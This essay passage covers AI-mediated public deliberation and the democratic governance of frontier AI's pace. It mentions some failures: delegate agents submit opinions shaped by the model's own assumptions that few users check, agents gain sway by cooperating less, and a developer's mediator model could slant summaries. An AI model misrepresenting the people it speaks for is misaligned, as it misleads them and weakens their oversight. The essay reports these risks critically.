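The researchers trained the writing model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model mainly on how earlier participants had ranked statements. Neither model learned to judge whether an argument was sound.

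The voting rule, the Schulze method, chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. If three statements beat each other in a circle, it disregards the narrowest majority. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all of them. The machine therefore relies heavily on aggregation, though people vote on wordings they helped shape.

### What the experiments found

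More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part, most of them through an online recruitment platform.

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Full procedure | 1,692 in 349 groups | People preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time, and agreement rose by about 8 points |
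| Revision with and without the criticisms | 245 in 50 groups | Participants ranked statements higher when the machine had used their criticisms |
| Reading each other's opinions, with no mediator | 372 in 75 groups | Agreement did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 people resembling the UK population | Agreement rose, as in the full procedure |

The comparison with human mediators is less impressive than it sounds, because the mediators were ordinary participants, chosen at random, given instructions and promised a bonus. They won the other 44 per cent of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it took seconds and people took several minutes.

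Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the minority's percentage share of a group from the majority's. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a group split three to two scores 20. An average rise of eight points is therefore equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. After most rounds, though, participants reported that their view had not changed.

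It is also unclear how much of the change the AI caused. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge, but they could not reply to one another or criticise a draft, so this did not test ordinary conversation. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, opinions converged about as much, so this kind of mediation seems to bring people together whether or not a machine does it.

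The machine's statements reflected the minority's position as well as the majority's. The researchers estimated where each statement fell between support and opposition. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their position had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statement and 36 per cent after the criticisms. However, these weights measure how far a statement leans towards the minority's position, which it can do without including the minority's reasons.

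The Sortition Foundation recruited the participants in the virtual assembly, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks and considered nine questions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. Separate groups shifted in the same direction on several questions, which Tessler and colleagues connect with Habermas's idea that free debate leads to agreement. Another possible explanation is that the same model wrote every group's statements. The researchers tested whether the slant of the statements predicted how opinions changed and found no significant relationship, which makes a large effect less likely but does not rule out a small one.

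The assembly heard no experts and the machine does not check facts, so a false belief shared by everyone in a group will probably appear in the group's statement.

### From five people to a thousand

The experiments tested groups of at most five people, so they do not show that the machine solves Fishkin's trilemma. Tessler and colleagues (2026) think a model could technically process thousands of opinions, but warn that its statements might become short and bland in order to be acceptable to everyone. It would also be hard to check whether a statement based on a thousand opinions was faithful to them.

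They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements from ten tables at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could inspect each stage. But suppose 100 residents share an objection, and one of them sits at each table. If the machine drops the objection at most tables because the other nine people disagree, the final statement will barely reflect it. Tables would need a way to pass on objections as well as agreements.

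Language models may also be worse at predicting how people who write in non-standard English would vote. Tessler and colleagues propose showing people the predictions made about them so that they can correct mistakes. Participants who learn how the system works could exaggerate their views to influence the result.

AI can also help in a more limited way. On Stanford's online platform for Deliberative Polls, software manages the discussion while participants talk to each other. People rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators. The software makes small groups cheaper to run without using a model to infer what the participants collectively think.

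### Agents that deliberate for their users

Even when a machine mediates, everybody still has to read and write. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this requirement by letting AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. On their public website, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions without asking, write an opinion, propose a group statement and rank the other agents' proposals. Users can correct anything it has done, and they get a weekly email with one of its actions to review.

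The site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations when Low and colleagues analysed it. Agents that acted on their own wrote opinions more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a scale where 1 means identical). In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions from agents acting on their own began with the same phrase. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the agents may well have been filling gaps in their notes with the models' assumptions.

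Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion that an agent had submitted for them. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. An elected representative has opponents who publicise her mistakes, but when an agent misrepresents a user, hardly anyone else has a reason to notice.

Habermolt also provides some evidence that broad agreement produces bland statements. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions. The site's own method best represented the agents' users, but its statements averaged around 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A prompt asking for specific proposals produced statements that scored higher on this but represented the users less well. AI models did the scoring, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

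In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) simulated the people as well. They created fictional Americans with varied backgrounds and gave each one an agent to discuss AI safety policy. In all 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity, which real people would be unlikely to do. The researchers then forced trade-offs by having agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

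In 5,947 of these discussions, agents pulled the budget closer to their persona's wishes when the persona told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. Speaking later and stating preferences in numbers also helped. Asking an agent to argue more logically, and less through stories and emotion, made no significant difference. This tested an instruction about style rather than the quality of the arguments, but the results are still discouraging for anyone who hopes agents will let the better argument win. If users discovered these effects, they could all tell their agents to write longer messages and cooperate less.

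Simulated people can help researchers find such faults before a real event. They cannot make a decision more legitimate, because their approval does not mean that any real person has consented.

### Do people accept AI in deliberation?

The political scientists Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany for "Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation" (2025). Each respondent read about a deliberation in which either humans or AI carried out tasks such as moderating. People were less willing to join when AI did the work and expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was weaker among those who thought AI benefits society and stronger among those who saw it as a risk. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation based on attitudes to AI. This would be especially damaging for a discussion about AI policy, because the people most worried about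 the technology would be the most likely to stay away.

People who try such systems seem more accepting. Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans help set an AI safety budget in three ways and rate each out of ten. Taking part directly scored 7.6, sending an agent scored 6.9, and giving views to a single AI system that then decided alone scored 6.1. Participants did not rate sending an agent as significantly less fair than taking part directly. But taking part directly meant arguing with four AI agents, so the experiment included no discussion among people. Participants split evenly when asked to compare sending an agent with talking to other humans. Here too, people with positive attitudes to AI were more satisfied. The sample also came from an online survey platform whose users may be unusually comfortable with software.

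Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, perhaps because the agent's interview also made people think. Low and colleagues still consider it an open question whether people learn anything from a deliberation they don't take part in.

### Is it still deliberation?

Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but criticises a machine designed to generate consensus. According to the summary of this argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with each other. Habermas did not want deliberation organised around producing agreement. On Volpe's reading, consensus is a precondition of the right kind of discourse, much as political opponents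 must share a constitution's principles before they can argue under it.

Suppose five people use the machine to discuss the power plant by the river, and a resident writes that the company is hiding a safety report. At a town meeting, the engineer would have to answer her. With the machine, her accusation goes privately to a model, which might write that "the company should be open about safety". All five, including the engineer, can endorse that, so the machine has succeeded by its own measure, but nobody has found out whether the report exists. Predicted endorsement doesn't distinguish between people who have heard a convincing reason and people who have only read a sentence too vague to reject.

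Habermas's account of communicative action requires speakers to be ready to defend their claims, but no speaker takes on that responsibility for the group statement. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on and revising their own norms. The process fits Cohen's ideal slightly better, since participants give reasons, their rankings have equal weight, and they can reject a draft. But Cohen wants the reasons citizens give one another to determine the outcome, and here a reason reaches the others only if the model includes it. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly concludes that the machine's design gives humans a secondary role.

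Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean consensus. A statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, and people can endorse it as a fair summary. They also see these statements as proposals for further discussion, not binding decisions. This is a good answer if the discussion follows. The resident could then read that the group disagrees about whether the company is hiding something, and ask the engineer about it in person.

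They also argue that critics should consider the people whom a face-to-face meeting leaves out. A tenant who works nights can write a paragraph at noon, and nobody hears her accent, as is also the case on Polis. In post-experiment surveys, participants usually felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Writing has its own inequalities, because an engineer will probably produce a better paragraph than someone who left school at 15. But most citizens are never invited to a citizens' assembly, so their realistic alternative is an opinion poll or no say at all. The machine is a better form of consultation than a poll because it collects reasons and lets people object to the summary, though it doesn't make people answer each other.

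Zaghouani proposes changes to make the mediator more accountable. Each statement would list the conflicts it leaves unresolved and show which contributions influenced each clause. To check that influence, the system would rewrite the statement without a given contribution and compare the two versions. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and only humans could approve the final text. These safeguards still need testing, and checking every clause would use up some of the time the machine saves.

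### When a developer's model is the mediator

When the deliberation is about AI, the company that built the model may also have a stake in the outcome. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, Google's Gemini model drafted the group's budget for AI safety. There is no evidence that it favoured Google. But a company can influence a debate about its own regulation if its model writes the summary, and participants who see only that summary cannot easily tell whether the company has done so.

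A bias can matter here even if nobody intends it. In the same study, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence over the budget than agents running on four other companies' models, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. A bland statement could also help the developer, for instance if a dispute about whether Google should delay a new model ended in a statement that it should "release models responsibly".

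Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object more broadly that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of deliberation. Organisers could reduce the narrower conflict of interest by giving the same opinions to models from several companies, publishing all the drafts, and letting participants write the final text. DeepMind has published the Habermas Machine's code and data, which makes it easier for outsiders to look for bias.

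Using a competitor's model would help with a question about one company, but less with a question about the whole industry, since every developer might prefer weaker regulation. A human mediator with no stake in the industry would avoid this problem. In DeepMind's experiment, amateur mediators needed only a few more minutes than the machine, and participants preferred their statement 44 per cent of the time, so a group of five would lose fairly little by using one.

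## Can deliberation work under time pressure, secrecy and rivalry?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours of publication, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The choice affects almost everyone, but a few executives made it without having to justify it to anyone else.

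This choice would also be hard to open to public deliberation. Models change quickly, much of the evidence is secret, companies and governments are competing, and the effects will reach people in other countries and people not yet born.

### Who set the pace in 2026

In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Each pollster worded the question differently, and nobody had to discuss the drawbacks of a slowdown before answering, so the polls are better evidence of unease than of a considered judgement. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to create the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They said every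 company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The American government mostly left the decision to the companies. The White House science adviser David Sacks told them they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). The accord the companies signed with President Trump at the end of September relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety auditors. Amodei asked for binding laws on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Congress had passed none in the eleven weeks since his first essay, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. Anthropic had meanwhile acted alone. It postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and began a trial in which each new model must wait 14 days before it can help with research on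 the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Voters may have changed the situation in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives them at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes, so a law that Trump opposes would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In early December lawmakers still had no consensus on the core of a bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In Habermas's terms, public worry has passed through the sluice of an election, but Congress has not yet turned it into law.

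### An assembly takes months

Belgium's panel on AI met for three weekends between February and April 2024. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned an emissions target into policy proposals, took about nine months. Each leading AI developer now releases a stronger model every few months, so a new one appears every few weeks. If a panel studies one model, a newer one will probably have replaced it before the panel reports.

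Hélène Landemore, who defends the wisdom of large groups, accepts that there may be too little time for the process she would prefer. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes working in stages:

1. The most widely used chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never do, and AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
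2. People discuss and correct the draft online with each other, while AI systems moderate.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can amend or replace the earlier versions. The whole process would take several years.

The quick draft would be closer to aggregation than to deliberation, because people would answer a chatbot instead of each other. Landemore admits that its legitimacy would be limited and compares it to early democratic constitutions, which excluded women until later generations corrected them. The comparison is not very reassuring, since American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote. A draft that companies have already used to train several models may be equally hard to correct.

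A better reply is that assemblies do not have to keep up with individual AI models. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on an online forum, separates four tasks. An assembly is well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It is badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which specialists have to do quickly. Officials should choose the response to an emergency, within limits that an assembly helped to set in advance.

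An assembly's limits on AI work only if they outlast the models its members had in mind. Suppose an assembly decides in March that regulators must stop any model that scores above 80 on a certain hacking test. By July, developers may have abandoned the test. A rule to stop any model that can break into a hospital's computers without help would last longer, although specialists would have to decide whether a model could do this and how sure they needed to be.

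A standing body could also respond faster than one recruited from scratch. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates, some written by the developers. Members who had already been briefed could meet at short notice, but lobbyists could also find them more easily.

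Lawmakers could make time for deliberation by slowing AI development. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop its successor. That would leave time for three weekends of meetings if the organisers had already recruited the members. Anthropic's 14-day trial period allows two weekends at most.

Legislatures can be as slow as assemblies. The Belgian panel finished its work in roughly the time that Congress went without passing a law in response to Amodei's first essay. The objection that assemblies are too slow therefore applies to most democratic decisions about AI, and anyone who finds it decisive is in effect proposing to leave those decisions to executives and presidents.

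Some campaigners would stop AI development first and deliberate afterwards. AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. But people disagree about whether to stop, so an opponent can fairly object that the campaigners want their answer adopted before the debate. They can reply that continuing development also settles the question before the debate. A short halt is usually easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model, which is a reason to accept one while people deliberate. A halt still harms some people, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help to find, and the harm grows the longer it lasts.

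### Evidence that the public cannot see

People cannot deliberate about a model if they don't know it exists. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Nobody outside could have raised the question before employees spoke to a journalist. Siu (2025) complains in *Let the Public Govern AI* that the rules for models the public does use are also often written by a few people in private.

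Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company that publishes its training methods helps its competitors, and one that publishes every detail of a safety test might give attackers instructions. But a company may also keep a result secret because it is embarrassing, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason it has.

In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson, Gutmann's co-author, argued that secrecy is compatible with democracy if citizens can decide in public what kinds of secrets officials may keep, for how long, and who checks on them. For AI, an assembly might decide that developers can withhold the details of a dangerous test but must disclose that they ran it and whether the model passed.

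Someone trustworthy has to examine what the public cannot see. Amodei wants AI developers to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators could examine offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and publish their findings with limited restrictions to protect confidentiality and security.

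Suppose seven evaluators report that a model helped untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory step in 40 of 100 trials. They do not name the step, and two of the seven think the trials were unrealistically easy. A panel of citizens can decide whether 40 is too many, ask for harder trials, and make the company wait for the results. It can't judge for itself whether the trials resembled a real attack, because that depends on details it is not allowed to see. Citizens can therefore make many of the value judgements without the dangerous facts, but they rely heavily on the evaluators and need to be told when the evaluators disagree.

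Legislators have sometimes kept far more secret than they needed to. In 2023 the American Senate held nine "AI Insight Forums" that were open to technology executives but closed to the press and the public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, contrast them with the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which held public hearings even though its subject was national security. The comparison shows that legislators can discuss a sensitive subject largely in the open. Hickok and Rotenberg also think the closed forums helped cause several AI bills to fail. That is harder to establish, because the Senate's leader at the time blamed Republicans for walking away, and bills often fail after public hearings too.

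### Companies that can walk away

Cohen's ideal procedure assumes that there are no inequalities of power. In a 2009 essay excerpted at Crooked Timber, he argues that when power is unequal, people will not accept the discipline of reasoning together if they can easily leave whenever the argument goes against them. His example is a firm that can move its investments elsewhere at almost no cost, and so has little reason to discuss labour standards with its workers as equals.

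AI developers are less mobile than this firm in one respect. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), and a company cannot quickly move a large data centre and its power supply abroad. An American law would therefore be expensive to escape. But a developer can stay where it is and ignore the public's conclusions, as the companies that sponsored public forums were free to do. It can also tell the government that any restriction would give China the lead.

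On Cohen's account, it makes sense that some developers are asking for laws, since each might accept limits if its competitors could not avoid them. But Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and small ones can't. He may be right about the costs even if he is wrong about the motive. If small developers took part in the deliberation, the large ones would at least have to explain why a rule should apply to everyone, or accept exemptions for developers whose models pose little danger.

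Cohen argues that deliberative democrats sometimes need threats and open conflict to get a hearing from powerful people who will not reason in good faith. A reader at Crooked Timber objected that any tyrant could say the same. Cohen replied that pressure can make reasoning possible without determining its conclusion, much as someone might need an espresso to concentrate on a proof. The reader found the analogy poor because the espresso does not affect whether the proof is valid, whereas fear can change what people say about a policy.

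The objection is fair, but the pressure can be limited to getting people to take part. A government might give contracts only to developers that give evidence to an assembly and answer its recommendations. Developers could still argue that the recommendations are wrong. If the government refused contracts to developers that disagreed, it would be using power to settle the argument.

### Refusing to deliberate

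Iris Marion Young, who had argued that storytelling and rhetoric belong in deliberation, later asked whether some people should refuse to deliberate. Her article "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy" (2001) imagines an exchange between a deliberative democrat, who thinks citizens should meet with their opponents and look for terms everyone can accept, and an activist, who would rather picket, boycott or occupy buildings. The activist expects powerful people to dominate the meeting and thinks joining it makes an unfair process look fair.

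Opening the meeting to everyone does not fully answer the activist's objection. Young's deeper worry is that participants may share assumptions that favour one side, and so sincerely agree on something unjust. The Belgian panel's question, for example, presupposed that Europe should go on developing AI. Young thinks democracy needs both deliberation and criticism from outside, even though one person often cannot do both at once. She does not conclude that activists are always right to stay away.

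Levine (2026) complains in *Juergen Habermas (1929-2026)* that Young caricatured Habermas, who ends *The Theory of Communicative Action* by celebrating disruptive social movements. Habermas also defended civil disobedience, including 1980s protests against nuclear missiles in West Germany. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he treats it as a last resort for people who cannot otherwise get a hearing. Protesters outside an AI company's conference fit easily within the informal side of his two-track model.

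This defends Habermas better than it answers Young. He wanted civil disobedience to be non-violent and symbolic, and to appeal to the majority's own constitutional principles, so it is still a way of trying to persuade. Some of Young's activists want to stop something whether or not they persuade anyone, for instance by blocking the road to a new data centre. Cohen's view accommodates them better, because he accepts that harming an opponent's interests may be the only way to make them negotiate honestly.

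People who build AI can refuse to cooperate too. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has written an open letter asking workers at frontier companies to consider leaving. Here being able to leave easily helps the weaker side, since engineers whom every competitor wants to hire can pressure their employer in a way that no panel of citizens could. But if only the worried engineers leave, fewer people will remain at the company to argue for caution.

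### Who counts as affected?

Habermas's discourse principle (D) requires that everyone a norm might affect could agree to it, but these people are not always easy to identify. For a nuclear reactor, engineers can estimate the area that an accident would contaminate, but nobody can map the effects of frontier AI in this way. If American companies delay a model, they might postpone a medicine for a patient in Kenya, spare a Polish hospital a cyberattack, and let a programmer in India keep her job for another year.

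The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle, taken literally, is very demanding. Before a decision, nobody knows which option will win or whom it will affect, so everyone who might be affected should take part. In practice that would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. A narrower rule would include only those who must obey a law. For an American law on training AI models, that would include the developers but not the Kenyan patient.

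A reasonable compromise is that people abroad are owed a hearing and an answer, even where they have no vote. They often get neither. According to The Korea Times, the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of AI computing capacity. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in other countries.

A global assembly chosen by lot would correct this so thoroughly that the most powerful countries might not accept it. If organisers selected 1,000 people in proportion to population, about 175 would come from India, 170 from China and only 40 from the United States, even though the assembly would be discussing what American companies may do. Giving the United States and China extra seats might persuade them to take part, but it would reproduce some of the inequality the assembly was supposed to correct.

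Future generations can't take part, so somebody has to speak for them. In 2015 organisers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to deliberate as though they were living in 2060, and found that these groups paid more attention to long-term problems. Imagining future people may make participants less short-sighted, but they still don't know what those people would want. Someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who hopes for a cure can therefore both claim to speak for future generations.

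A more useful question is which decisions later generations could reverse. A developer that waits a year can still publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, but once it has published them it can't take them back. Participants can favour keeping an option open without knowing exactly what future people would choose.

### The stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. They want it to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both the developers and national governments. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), they and Andrew Sorota had already called for public deliberation by citizens chosen by lot.

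They describe a race between American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. The main argument American companies and officials make against binding rules is that China will win if America slows down, so ending the race between countries would also make the race between companies harder to defend.

Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could instead chase a hare, a small but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will chase it. In the same way, a developer or country might prefer that everyone slow down, and race only because it does not trust the others to do so.

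Illustrative payoffs show how much trust this takes. Suppose two rivals each get 4 if both hold back. A rival that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that holds back alone gets 0.

| Payoff to one side | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 4*p* and racing has a payoff of 3. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is above 3/4. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back should race, because holding back would have an expected payoff of only 2. But if each side is confident enough that the other will hold back, both hold back, and neither has a reason to change its mind.

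More rivals make this harder. If a developer has four competitors and a single defection ruins the slowdown, all four have to hold back. If they decide independently, the developer must be about 93 per cent sure that each one will, since 0.93 to the fourth power is roughly 3/4.

A prisoner's dilemma is different because racing is better whatever the other side does. For example, racing might yield 5 when the other side holds back and 1 when both race, with the other payoffs unchanged.

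| Payoff to one side | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

Racing now gives a government a payoff exactly 1 higher whether its rival races or holds back, so no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice. The payoffs have to change, for instance through a penalty for racing. The expected penalty must be greater than 1, so if the penalty is 4, inspectors must have more than a one-in-four chance of catching a government that races.

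Whether AI is a stag hunt therefore depends on how much each side wants to win alone. Landemore and Tang say that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely will agree, but someone who thinks the danger is tiny may value the lead more than a shared slowdown, and for that person the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so governments could easily disagree about which game they are in.

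The players' statements are mixed. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which sounds as if he would rather have the lead. According to Eunews, Amodei wants to slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows, so he does not expect to trust China soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that when Anthropic builds powerful models to set an example of safety, it also induces other companies to race. A company may sincerely want to cooperate and still convince everybody else that it is racing.

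### What an assembly would add to inspection

Landemore and Tang argue that hunters need assurance that the others are staying at their posts. That assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply some verification. But the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a competitor has limited reason to trust the evaluators' reports, and a foreign government has less.

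An assembly of a thousand people chosen by lot cannot tell whether a country is secretly training a model in an undeclared data centre. To find out what China is doing, the United States will probably trust its own specialists more than a group of strangers, some of whom live under the Chinese government and may be afraid to contradict it. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles by letting each side's inspectors visit the other's sites.

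An assembly could do more by deciding what the inspectors should look for. "Holding back" might mean smaller training runs, a longer wait between models, or a ban on letting models build their successors, and each definition helps some companies and countries more than others. Rivals might find it easier to accept a rule written by people with no stake in a particular developer than one written by Anthropic. Inspectors can also check a specific rule, such as a 90-day wait, but not a promise to proceed responsibly.

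Public attention might also change the payoffs. If a country that ignored the assembly's rule lost enough goodwill to reduce the value of racing from 3 to 2, the trust needed in the stag hunt would fall from 3/4 to 1/2. But the country would lose that goodwill only if people around the world had heard of the assembly and cared what it decided. As Lafont argues, citizens who took no part have no duty to adopt its view.

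Landemore had suggested in August that countries could also exclude those that rejected a global constitution from joint safety research and from arrangements to supply chips or computing power. Countries other than the United States and China have only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, so they would have little leverage over either. Landemore compares the constitution to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gradually gained weight because governments and campaigners kept citing it. An AI constitution would have much less time to do the same if AI systems start building their own successors within a few years, as some people expect.

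No government appears to have taken up the proposal by early December. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly already exists, but Tech Policy Press reported in 2025 that it would focus on climate change at first. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have preferred to talk to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, which the White House said would meet by November. Its aims include sharing good practice on testing models and creating a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

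When Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The American treasury secretary announced this on television, but no written statement included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An unwritten agreement gives inspectors nothing definite to check and citizens in either country very little to discuss. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would presumably include rules from a global assembly.
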